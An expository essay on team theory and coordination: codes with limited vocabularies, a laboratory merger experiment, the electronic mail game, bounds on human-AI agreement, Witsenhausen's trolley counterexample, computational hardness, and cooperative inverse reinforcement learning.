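A clerk who can't tell which words the customer knows should answer "a saw" with a wide selection, because most people who say it know no other term. Customers who know "bow saw" then do best to say it when they want either kind of saw, so that the clerk brings both. This gives an average of 25/3, or 8.33.

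If the clerk remembers that this customer knows the term, but the customer doesn't realise it, the customer will still speak in the cautious way, and the clerk has to interpret the words accordingly. The same thing happens if the customer realises that the clerk remembers, but the clerk is unsure of this. Blume and Board show that if each further level of knowledge is much rarer than the one before, no finite level gets the pair back to 8.67.

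The loss averaged over all customers is small, however, because these encounters are rare. If one customer in a hundred knows the term, the average loss is at most 0.0033.

Blume and Board prove a more general result for common-payoff games. If the listener can almost always guess correctly which messages the speaker has available, the best equilibrium is worth almost as much as it would be if the available messages were common knowledge. To see why, suppose the speaker uses the best plan for the messages they actually have, and the listener follows the best plan for the messages the speaker probably has. The two plans mismatch only when the listener guesses wrong, which is rare. The team's best equilibrium must be at least as good as this pair of plans.

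This result is about the best equilibrium, so it does not rule out babbling. It also covers only which messages are available, so it does not determine what a signal such as Alice's light means when the players have never agreed on its meaning.

If interests differ even partly, the same kind of uncertainty can destroy communication altogether. In another of Blume and Board's examples, an adviser and a principal each decide whether to join a venture. Only the adviser knows whether conditions are good or bad, which are equally likely. When they are good, the payoffs, with the adviser's first, are:

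| | Principal joins | Principal stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser joins | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| Adviser stays out | 2, −10 | 1, 1 |

When conditions are bad, both get 1 if they stay out, and both lose 9 or 10 if anyone joins. If it is common knowledge that the adviser has two messages to choose from, one message can mean "join" and the other "stay out", and each player gets 2 on average.

Suppose instead that the adviser may have only one message available, and that each further level of knowledge about this is less likely than the one before. Both players then always stay out and get 1, for the following reasons:

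1. A principal who suspects that the adviser had no choice of message learns too little from it to risk losing 10, and stays out.
2. An adviser who thinks the principal is probably in this position stays out too. But if conditions are good, the adviser would still like the principal to join, since that pays the adviser 2 instead of 1, and so would send any message that might persuade the principal.
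3. A principal who knows that the adviser has both messages, but thinks the adviser is probably reasoning in this way, cannot trust an invitation to join. This principal also stays out, which gives an adviser at the next level a reason to stay out, and so on.

The second step depends on the conflict of interest. Blume and Board study a similar game in which an adviser who stays out gains nothing if the principal joins. They find an equilibrium in which messages work again once the players know enough about each other's vocabulary.

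## Firms with one goal and limited communication

In Groves and Radner's model, an enterprise could report the exact quantity it wanted in a single message. People usually have far fewer words than facts to report, so they lose some information even when both sides agree on what every word means.

### The best code with a few signals

Suppose an inspector measures how full a storage tank is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. The inspector can send the pump operator one of *n* signals, and the operator then sets the pump for level *a*. If the true level is *t*, both lose (*t* − *a*)². The best code assigns each signal a range of levels, and we can find the ranges in three steps.

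1. A signal tells the operator only that t lies in a certain range. The average squared error is smallest if the operator sets the pump for the midpoint.
2. If the range has width w, the average squared error around its midpoint is w²/12. The level falls in that range with probability w, so the range adds w³/12 to the expected loss.
3. The widths must add up to 1. Because w³ rises ever more steeply, the total is smallest when every range has the same width, 1/n.

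The expected loss is therefore n × (1/n)³/12, or

1/(12n²)

With one signal, which conveys nothing, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two signals, the operator sets the pump for 1/4 on hearing "low" and 3/4 on hearing "high", and the loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. With four, it is 1/192, or about 0.005. Doubling the number of signals cuts the loss to a quarter of what it was, so the first few signals remove most of it.

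If every signal has its own meaning, no inferior code is an equilibrium. The inspector chooses the signal whose range has the midpoint closest to the true level, so the boundary between two neighbouring ranges lies halfway between their midpoints, and the two ranges must be equally wide. Inferior equilibria are still possible when signals share a meaning. One is babbling, and another is a code that divides the scale equally among only some of the signals, if the operator treats each unused signal as a synonym for one in use.

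### Words that cover two quantities

Inferior codes can survive if the inspector has to report two quantities, such as the tank's level and its temperature. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel study common-payoff games of this kind in *Voronoi Languages* (2009), with any number of quantities and a limited number of words.

In their model, each word has a prototype, which is the case that the listener assumes on hearing it. The speaker uses the word whose prototype is closest to the truth. This divides the possible cases into regions with straight boundaries, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. The listener sets each prototype to the best estimate for its region, which is the region's average if the loss is the squared distance. A Voronoi language is a code that meets both conditions. Jäger and colleagues prove that the Voronoi languages that use every word are exactly the strict Nash equilibria,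 in which anyone who changes alone does worse. Each word then covers a region without gaps or dents, so if two shades count as "blue", every shade between them does too.

Suppose that level and temperature both run from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and there are only two words. The possible cases form a square. One Voronoi language cuts it down the middle, so the words indicate only whether the level is high or low. The expected loss is 5/48, or about 0.104. Another cuts the square along its diagonal, so the words mean roughly "more full than hot" and "more hot than full". Its expected loss is 1/9, or about 0.111. Neither the inspector nor the operator can improve on the diagonal code by acting alone.

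The diagonal code would not last in an evolving population, because speakers and listeners who tilt the boundary slightly, and adjust the prototypes to match, do better with each other. But Jäger and colleagues show that other inferior languages are stable. If the temperature varies somewhat more than the level, the pair should use its two words to report the temperature. A pair that uses them to report the level instead can improve by small steps only if the temperature's range is at least 1.22 times as wide as the level's. At 1.2 times, the better language has an expected loss of 0.113 and the worse one 0.141. Radner's theorem does not exclude the worse language, because the operator observes a word that the inspector chose, which means the team is not static.

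When some cases are more common than others, Jäger and colleagues find that languages draw fine distinctions among the common ones and use a single word for large regions of rare ones. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* adds the possibility that the listener mistakes a word for a similar one. Speakers then do best by giving clearly different words to cases that would be harmful to confuse.

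### A code for each department

The most common cases differ from one department of a firm to another, so departments need precise words for different things. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) examine how this should affect a firm's organisation. They leave incentives aside, so their firm is a team.

In one model, a salesman learns a client's problem and describes it to an engineer. The salesman and engineer can learn only a limited number of words, so a word may cover several problems, and the engineer has to search through all of them. The more problems a word covers, the more work the search takes. The best code therefore has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems.

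Suppose there are four possible problems and people can learn only two words. In department A, 85 per cent of clients have problem 1 and 5 per cent have each of the others. In department B, 85 per cent have problem 4 and 5 per cent have each of the others. The engineers search through the following number of problems per client, on average:

| Code | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| One word for problem 1, one for 2, 3 and 4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
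| One word for problem 4, one for 1, 2 and 3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| One word for 1 and 2, one for 3 and 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the departments must share a code, the third code is best, although each department's own code would suit it better. Using either department's code for both would raise the average to 2.1.

Crémer and colleagues prove that it is never optimal for an engineer who works with two salesmen to learn a separate dialect for each, if everyone can learn the same fixed number of words. For example, suppose there are six problems and the engineer can learn five words. If the engineer learns three words for one salesman, each covering two problems, and two words for the other, each covering three, then every word is vague. With a single five-word code for everyone, four of the problems could have their own words. They concede that their result is too strong, because real people can learn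 extra words with extra effort, but they expect the benefit of additional dialects to fall steeply.

Incompatible codes can cause fatal mistakes. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. According to the investigation that Crémer and colleagues cite, the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not. The fighter pilots therefore expected no American helicopters in the no-fly zone, while the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the rules by being there.

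### A manager who translates

Departments need a shared code only if they have something to gain from talking to each other. In an example from Crémer and colleagues, two departments each have a salesman and an engineer, and each engineer can serve one client a day. Suppose each salesman finds two clients on half of all days and none on the others, independently of the other salesman. Working separately, the departments serve an average of one client a day between them, but they serve 1.5 if a busy department can pass a client to an idle one. To do this, a salesman must be able to describe a client's problem to either engineer.

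A firm can also do this without a shared code by using hierarchy. It hires a manager who understands both codes, identifies the client's problem, and describes it to the other department in that department's code. Engineers keep their own department's code, even though a third of their clients come from the other department. With the problems in the table above, the engineers search through an average of 1.83 problems per client.

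Suppose a client brings in 1, the manager costs 0.05 a day, and the manager's own searches cost nothing. The firm's daily profit then depends on what it costs an engineer to search through one problem.

| Cost per problem searched | Separate departments | Shared code | Translating manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

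If searching is cheap, vague words do little harm and the shared code is best. The manager is worth hiring only when the search cost is between 0.20 and 0.31. Above that range, the departments should keep their precise codes and give up the extra clients. Crémer and colleagues prove that the three arrangements come in this order as the search cost rises, whenever the manager is cheap enough to be worth hiring at all.

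This manager doesn't supervise anyone, and nobody in the firm needs supervision. The model gives a reason for hierarchy that would hold even if every employee were perfectly loyal. It also implies that firms should need fewer layers of management as computers make searching easier. Crémer and colleagues describe how Microsoft decentralised after adopting common categories for finance and personnel throughout the company. That fits the model, but a single case cannot rule out other explanations.

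### A merger in the laboratory

Crémer and colleagues assume the firm can choose the best code for its structure. But when two firms merge, each already has a code. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created this situation with students at the California Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

Two students formed a "firm", and both had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the experimenter pointed out eight of the photographs in a particular order to one student, the manager. The manager had to describe them so that the other student, the employee, could pick them out in the same order. Each earned $1 minus the time in seconds divided by 300, so they had the same payoff. They played 20 rounds and took turns as manager.

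One pair began by describing a photograph as showing three people, two men in ties and a woman with short blond hair, looking at charts on two computers. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time for a round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 48 seconds in round 20.

Weber and Camerer then merged two firms. A manager from one firm described the pictures to two employees at once, a former partner and a student from the other firm, for ten more rounds. They ran 11 of these sessions. The average times were:

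| Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Last five before the merger | 52 |
| First after the merger | 130 |
| First five after the merger | 111 |
| Last five after the merger | 61 |

Every merged firm was slower in its first five rounds than its members had been just before the merger. The new employees needed time to learn the manager's phrases. One had never heard of the professor whose name the other two used for a picture. The new employees' learning also slowed the manager's old partners, who took 114 seconds in the first round after the merger.

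Weber and Camerer also ran five sessions with groups of three from the beginning, to check whether managers find it harder to instruct two people than one. These groups were no slower than the pairs. The merged firms also did better than beginners, so part of what they had learned was still useful. They needed only three people to do work that had previously taken four, and if we count that saving, the merger paid off from the sixth round.

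Before the merger, the students earned money for predicting the merged firm's average time. They guessed 69 seconds on average, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 guesses were too low. Afterwards they tended to blame the people from the other firm instead of the difference in codes. In a follow-up study, *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), students bid the extra pay they would require to join a merged group. Their estimates of the merger's cost were fairly accurate overall, but the lowest bidders, who got the places, were too optimistic.

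The merged firms were not quite teams, because each employee earned money only for their own speed, while the manager earned the average of the two. But nobody could profit from misunderstanding a description, so conflicting interests are unlikely to explain the delay.

### When messages may not arrive

The models so far assume that every message reaches the listener. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that when messages sometimes get lost, confirmations meant to solve the problem can make coordination impossible.

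In one example, a sales manager learns each morning whether there is a rush order, which happens on 40 per cent of days. On those days the sales office and the plant should both switch to a rush schedule, and on other days neither should. The sales manager and the plant manager each get 1 if both choose the right schedule and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If only one switches, that manager loses 2 and the other gets 0.

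On rush days, the sales manager's computer sends an e-mail to the plant manager's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each manager sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

Suppose the sales manager keeps to the normal schedule on ordinary days. The rest follows by induction, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

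1. A plant manager who has received nothing is either having an ordinary day, with probability 0.6, or has missed the message on a rush day, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. An ordinary day is far likelier, so the plant manager doesn't switch.
2. A sales manager who knows about a rush order but has received no confirmation must consider two possibilities. Either the first message got lost (0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the plant manager has heard nothing, and so won't switch, is 0.1/0.19, or 53 per cent. Switching is worthwhile only if that chance is below a third, because it gains 1 if the other switches and loses 2 otherwise. The sales manager therefore doesn't switch.
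3. A plant manager who has received the first message, but no reply to the confirmation, faces the same odds. There is a 53 per cent chance that the sales manager is in the position described in step 2 and won't switch. The plant manager doesn't switch either, and the argument repeats for any number of messages.

The managers never switch, and each gets 0.6 on average. A more reliable connection would not help, because if each message fails with probability ε, the chance in steps 2 and 3 is 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than a half. Even after 20 confirmations, the managers lack common knowledge of the rush order. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result survives more realistic timing of messages and can extend to more than two players.

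With these payoffs, both managers would do better without the confirmations. If the computer sent only one message, the sales manager would switch on every rush day, because nine times out of ten the plant manager would switch too. The sales manager would then average 0.88 and the plant manager 0.96. By contrast, additional information cannot hurt a team that plays its best plan.

Now suppose that both managers lose 2 whenever only one of them switches. They are then a team, and a simple rule works: the sales manager switches on every rush day, and the plant manager switches if the first message arrives. They ignore the confirmations. The expected payoff is

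0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.88

compared with 0.6 if they never switch. The rule is an equilibrium because keeping the normal schedule is no longer safe. A sales manager who has received no confirmation still thinks it more likely than not that the plant manager has heard nothing. Switching therefore has an expected payoff of −0.58. But not switching has one of −0.95, because the plant manager may have received the message and switched alone, and that now costs the sales manager 2 as well.

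No other rule averages more than 0.88. For instance, the average would be 0.85 if the sales manager waited for one confirmation before switching. But never switching is also an equilibrium in this team, so the managers still need to agree on the rule.

### How much a person and an AI must say to agree

If the channel is reliable, the remaining question is how many messages people need. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) derives a minimum number for N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives.

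Each objective is a function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents have different information about the state, so their expectations of that number may differ. They agree if, for every objective, any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi makes the agents' task as easy as possible in most respects by assuming that they reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, report honestly, and know what kind of information the others have.

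Even so, Nayebi proves that there are objectives and prior beliefs for which any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε)

An earlier version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives a minimum of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for one pair and one objective when the agents share a uniform prior. The storage tank shows how this number can arise. With T bits, the inspector can lead the operator to at most 2^T different estimates. Each estimate is within ε of the truth for a range of levels at most 2ε long, so together they cover at most 2^T × 2ε of the scale, and this product must be at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent probability, the inspector needs 5.6 bits, or six in practice.

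This case has a common prior, so the minimum applies to teams as well as to agents with different beliefs. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI is intractable and that designers should focus on a few objectives.

The formula supports this conclusion only if the number of independent objectives is enormous. For one person and one assistant, a thousand objectives at 5.6 bits each come to 5,600 bits, about as much as a paragraph of plain text. Nayebi's example of an intractable case has a separate objective for every state of the world, and the number of states can be exponentially large. The theorem does not show that human values have this structure. If objectives are related, the assistant can learn something about several of them at once, and an assistant that already knows a lot about people starts from a better prior than the uniform one.

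The factor N² comes from adding up the minimum for every pair of agents, and it matters little for one principal and one agent. In larger groups, an announcement to everyone can inform many pairs at once. For example, if only the inspector knows the tank's level, six bits are enough for any number of operators.

Nayebi also gives a method by which perfectly rational agents always reach agreement, though the number of messages can grow with the number of possible states. Agents with limited computing power need much longer to guarantee agreement. In one example, with two agents, a common prior and very loose tolerances, the upper limit on the number of steps is greater than the number of atoms in the universe. That limit applies to a method that requires the agents to behave almost exactly like perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that every method would be so slow.

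Team members can also agree without doing well. If neither the inspector nor the operator has looked at the tank, both expect it to be half full. They agree without exchanging any bits, and their expected loss is 1/12. Conversely, team members can act well while disagreeing about a great deal. A watchman may know the wind, the tide and the depth of both channels, but the pilot needs only one bit to choose the safe channel. Nayebi's framework allows for this, since the agents can take as their objective whether a given action is best, instead of trying to agree on everything that makes it best.

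## Witsenhausen's problem: informing a partner through one's actions

A team member who can't send messages can still inform a partner by changing something the partner will see. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published the best-known problem of this kind in 1968. In it, two people with the same goal each act once, but for many versions of the problem nobody knows their best plan.

Suppose a trolley stands on a long straight track, and two workers want it to end up at a mark. Positions are in metres from the mark.

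1. The trolley starts at x₀, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The morning worker sees x₀ exactly and pushes the trolley by u₁, so that it stands at x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Pushing is hard work and costs k²u₁².
3. The evening worker measures the trolley's position in fog and gets y = x₁ + v. The error v is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. The evening worker has a motor and moves the trolley back by u₂, free of charge. It ends at x₂ = x₁ − u₂, and missing the mark costs x₂².

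The workers share both costs, so they are a team that wants to minimise

E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

If the morning worker could leave a note saying where the trolley started, he would not need to push it. The evening worker would move it back by exactly x₀, and the total cost would be zero.

### Pushing the trolley away from the mark

Researchers usually take k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The penalty for pushing the trolley five metres is then 1, the same as for leaving it one metre from the mark.

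The simplest plans are linear. The morning worker pushes the trolley a fixed fraction *a* of the way to the mark, and the evening worker moves it back by a fixed fraction of the reading. With the best fraction for the evening worker, the expected cost is

a² + 25(1 − a)²/(25(1 − a)² + 1)

Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the minimum linear cost is exactly 1 − k², or 0.96. This is only slightly lower than the cost when the morning worker does nothing, which is 25/26, or 0.9615. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) lists the best linear cost as 0.961852, which must be slightly too high, since doing nothing has a lower cost.

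Witsenhausen proposed a different rule, in which the morning worker pushes the trolley to −5 or 5, whichever is nearer. The average cost of the pushes is 0.404. The evening worker only needs to know which side of the mark the trolley is on, and misjudges this only if the measurement is off by more than five metres, so the remaining error adds almost nothing to the total cost.

Pushes are shorter under a rule with more stopping places. Suppose the morning worker pushes the trolley to the nearest multiple of 7. The average squared push is 7²/12, for the same reason as in the storage tank example, which gives an average cost of 0.04 × 49/12 = 0.163. The evening worker assumes the trolley is at the multiple of 7 nearest to the reading. This is wrong only if the measurement is off by more than 3.5 metres, which happens about once in 2,150 days. The trolley then ends up seven metres from the mark,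 so these mistakes add 49/2,150, or 0.023, to the average cost.

| Morning worker's rule | Cost of pushing | Cost of missing the mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push all the way to the mark | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (push 4% of the way) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Go to −5 or 5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Go to the nearest multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
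| Four-step rule of 2012 | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

Under the fifth rule, a trolley that starts at 5 goes to 7, farther from where both workers want it. The morning worker pushes it there so that the evening worker can tell where it is, but someone who knew the goal and not the plan might think the morning worker was careless or disloyal. Control theorists call this use of actions to inform a partner signalling. It also happens when an assistant informs a person by deferring to them or by hiding something from them, as later sections describe.

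Putting the stopping places closer together shortens the pushes but makes the evening worker confuse neighbouring places more often. Slightly sloped steps also help. If the evening worker always treats the trolley as standing exactly at 7, the morning worker does best to push it only 96 per cent of the way there, because the effort of pushing it the last few centimetres outweighs the gain in accuracy. This lowers the cost of the fifth rule from 0.186 to about 0.18.

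*Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) found the rule in the last row, which has four slightly sloped steps on each side of the mark and a cost of 0.16692462. Earlier searches had lowered the cost from 0.190 to 0.1701, 0.1673 and then 0.1671. *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample* (Tseng and Tang, 2017) developed another method, which reached a record low cost according to *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems* (2019).

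### Both workers have to change together

Suppose the evening worker reads 5.6. If the morning worker follows the best linear rule, the best estimate of the trolley's position is 5.4. If the morning worker always moves the trolley to −5 or 5, the trolley is almost certainly at 5. If the morning worker rounds its position to a multiple of 7, the trolley is almost certainly at 7. The meaning of the reading depends on the morning worker's rule, much as the meaning of a hint did in Hanabi.

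A worker who changes rule alone therefore makes things worse. The expected costs of four combinations are:

| Morning worker | Evening worker moves it back by 96% of the reading | Evening worker assumes it is at −5 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes 4% of the way | 0.96 | 10.54 |
| Goes to −5 or 5 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

This resembles Hi-Lo, except that lower numbers are better. The best linear plan is a Nash equilibrium even if the workers may use any rule they like:

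1. If the morning worker uses a linear rule, x₁ is normally distributed, and the best estimate of it is a fixed fraction of the reading. The evening worker's best reply is therefore linear.
2. If the evening worker moves the trolley back by a fraction *b* of the reading, the morning worker wants to minimise k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − b)²x₁². The best x₁ is a fixed fraction of x₀, so this best reply is linear too.
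3. Neither worker can gain with another linear rule, because the plan is already the best linear one.

Workers who settle on this plan pay nearly six times the lowest known cost.

Rounding also requires a shared convention about stopping places. If the morning worker moves the trolley to −5 or 5 while the evening worker expects multiples of 7, the expected cost is 5.8. A pair who have never agreed on stopping places can avoid this risk if the morning worker does nothing and the evening worker moves the trolley back by exactly the reading. Only the measurement error then remains, and the cost is 1.

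### Why Radner's theorem does not apply

As in the warehouse example, the cost is a quadratic function of the two actions, all the random quantities are normally distributed, and the workers share a goal. There, these features made the best rules linear and the equilibrium unique. But Radner's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires a static team and the morning worker's push changes what the evening worker sees.

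In a static team with a convex cost, the average of two plans never costs more than the average of their costs. The trolley problem violates this. With linear rules, the cost has two minima, both about 0.96. In one, the morning worker pushes the trolley 4 per cent of the way and leaves the rest to the evening worker. In the other, the morning worker pushes it 96 per cent of the way. If the morning worker pushes it halfway, the cost is 1.11 even with the evening worker's best reply, because a push that long adds substantial cost without removing the uncertainty.

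Witsenhausen later showed that one can rewrite such a problem as a static team problem, in which observations don't depend on anyone's actions. The rewriting moves the dependence into the cost function and makes it nonconvex, so Radner's theorem still doesn't apply.

An information structure is classical if everyone who acts knows everything that earlier actors knew. It is nonclassical if someone's action can affect what a later actor observes, but the later actor does not learn what that person knew. Under a classical structure, problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal noise have linear solutions that are easy to compute. Witsenhausen's problem became known as a counterexample because it showed that this fails under a nonclassical structure.

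The information does not have to be fully classical for linear rules to be best. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, review two exceptions:

- Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are best if the information is partially nested, meaning that anyone whose observation depends on another member's action also knows what that member knew.
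- Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear rules are best in a family of similar problems if the cost contains no product of the two actions. In the trolley problem, the squared final distance contains the product of u₁ and u₂.

The best rule also depends on the objective. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, replaced the expected cost with the induced norm, which measures how much a system can amplify disturbances in the worst case, and showed that linear rules are then optimal. Rounding works under expected cost because large measurement errors are rare, but a worst-case measure doesn't take into account how rare they are.

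Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, write the conditions for a person-by-person optimal plan as a pair of coupled integral equations and prove that these have a unique solution. Uniqueness can hold only for some parameters or some classes of rules, because with k = 0.2 and σ = 5 both of the best linear plans are person-by-person optimal.

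### How much better than linear can a plan be?

Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that the ratio of the best linear plan's cost to the cost of rounding has no upper limit. Suppose the trolley starts farther away but is easier to push, with σ = 100 and k = 0.01. The best linear plan still costs almost 1. If the morning worker instead pushes the trolley to the nearest multiple of 10, the pushes cost 0.00083 on average and the evening worker's mistakes cost 0.00006, so the linear plan costs more than a thousand times as much. As σ grows and k shrinks in proportion, the workers can space the stopping places ever farther apart while the cost of pushing stays close to zero, so the ratio grows without limit.

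Lu and Li worked out exactly when linear rules are best. If σ is at most 0.5, so that the fog blurs the trolley's position by at least twice as much as its starting point varies, linear rules are best whatever the value of k. For larger σ, they are best only if k is at least a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is 1.98, which makes the penalty for pushing the trolley one metre almost four times the penalty for leaving it one metre from the mark. The usual example has k = 0.2, far below this threshold.

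Just below the threshold, the advantage of nonlinear rules may be tiny. Lu and Li searched for better plans at 106 combinations of k and σ below the threshold and found them at only 39. Their theorem implies that better plans exist at the other 67 too, but the gains may come only from very unusual starting positions.

Longer chains of workers can make even the best linear plan hard to find. Zhu and Başar add a worker in the middle, who sees the trolley through fog and whose pushing also adds to the team's cost. With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, they found three linear plans that no small adjustment improves. In the best one, with a cost of 0.90, the first two workers share the pushing. If σ is below about 4.7, the first worker should do nearly all of it, and if σ is above about 5.3, the first two should do almost nothing and leave the job to the last. The best plan changes abruptly at both points,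 so a slightly wrong estimate of σ can lead the team to a completely wrong division of work.

### The optimum is still unknown

Witsenhausen proved that a best plan exists, but nobody has written one down for k = 0.2 and σ = 5. In November 2026, Zhu and Başar wrote that the general two-worker problem still had no known closed-form solution.

Lu and Li's October 2026 paper helps explain why. They prove that no "tame" rule for the morning worker is optimal when k is below the threshold. Tame rules include all those made of finitely many pieces, each with a formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. If a tame rule moves the trolley from x₀ to x₁, the ratio x₁/x₀ either approaches a fixed value or grows without bound as x₀ grows. They show that under an optimal rule the ratio stays bounded but keeps rising and falling, however far away the trolley starts. They used an AI model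 to expand their arguments into detailed derivations.

This rules out an exact formula of the usual kind, but not a very good approximation. Rounding to multiples of 7, for instance, isn't optimal because its ratio x₁/x₀ approaches 1, but the ratio at great distances hardly affects the expected cost. With σ = 5, the probability that the trolley starts more than 50 metres from the mark is about 10⁻²³. Lu and Li's result does not establish how close the 2012 rule is to the optimum. Grover, Park and Sahai had shown in 2013 that suitable plans come within a constant factor of the optimal cost for all values of k and σ. That guarantee is much looser than readers might infer from the decimals in the search results.

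### Why computers cannot simply find the best plan

A team with a finite number of observations and actions could in principle try every combination of strategies. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) discuss two agents who each observe a number from 1 to *N* and choose one of *M* actions. With 20 possible observations and four actions, each agent has 4²⁰ strategies, and the team has about 10²⁴ combinations to try.

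Cleverer methods help in many cases, but the general team problem is NP-hard. Deciding whether a two-agent team like this one can keep its cost below a given level is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

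A map-colouring game shows how even a simple team can face a computationally hard problem. Two clerks in separate rooms each receive the name of a country and must answer with one of three colours. They lose 1 if they receive the same country and name different colours, or if they receive neighbouring countries and name the same colour. Otherwise they lose nothing. The clerks can avoid all losses exactly when three colours are enough to colour the map without giving neighbours the same colour, and deciding this for an arbitrary map is NP-complete.

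The clerks' team is static, so the hardness comes from the discrete choices, which Radner's theorem excludes. One clerk's best reply to the other's strategy is easy to compute, so the clerks can take turns improving until they reach a Nash equilibrium. But they may have no practical way to tell whether a better plan exists.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also prove that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem, in which positions and measurement errors are whole numbers, is NP-complete. They suggest that this explains why earlier attempts to find an efficient method failed. Their theorem covers a family of problems with arbitrary probabilities, so it does not show that the case with k = 0.2 and normal noise is hard.

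Continuous quantities do not make the general problem easy either. A single controller who remembers all past observations can usually approximate the best plan on a fine grid, in a number of steps that grows as a power of the accuracy required. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give evidence that no comparable method exists for teams in general, assuming that P ≠ NP and some related conjectures hold.

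In *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies*, Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017) prove that a fine enough grid brings the cost as close to the optimum as desired in a large class of team problems, including Witsenhausen's. The workers would still have to solve the problem on the grid, where the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of points.

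Teams that act repeatedly face an even harder problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plan is NEXP-complete for two or more agents who each see only part of the situation and act over a limited number of steps. No method can solve every problem of this kind in polynomial time, even if P = NP. The problem is hard partly because a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations an agent might have made. If an agent receives one yes-or-no observation before each of ten decisions, there are 2,046 such sequences, and with 20 decisions there are more than two million.

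## An AI assistant and its off switch

People can use their actions to inform a partner, as the morning worker did with the trolley. For instance, they can show an AI assistant what they want. Assistance games model this situation, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard formulation.

1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities.
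2. The human observes θ and the assistant does not.
3. In each round, both players see the current state *s* and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see what the other did, and the state changes.

The assistant's aim is fixed from the start, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

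Assistance games are easier to solve than most team problems in which members act repeatedly, because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal plan in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its beliefs about θ, so the plan need not cover every possible history. They reduce the search for an optimal plan to a problem with a single decision maker, which can still be hard. The solution is the best the human and the assistant can do if they agree on a plan before the human learns θ.

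### Teaching instead of performing well

Suppose a human needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She makes two items of her choice while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If she simply makes whichever item she values more, she makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ is 1/4 on average and makes 90 staples. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that θ is exactly 1/2 and make 50 of each.

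Now suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Assistant makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 herself and gains 4.10 from the assistant. In general, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The assistant's replies are still optimal after this change, so the pair are in equilibrium. Their average payoff rises from 69 to 69.27, and telling the assistant the exact value of θ would add less than 0.01.

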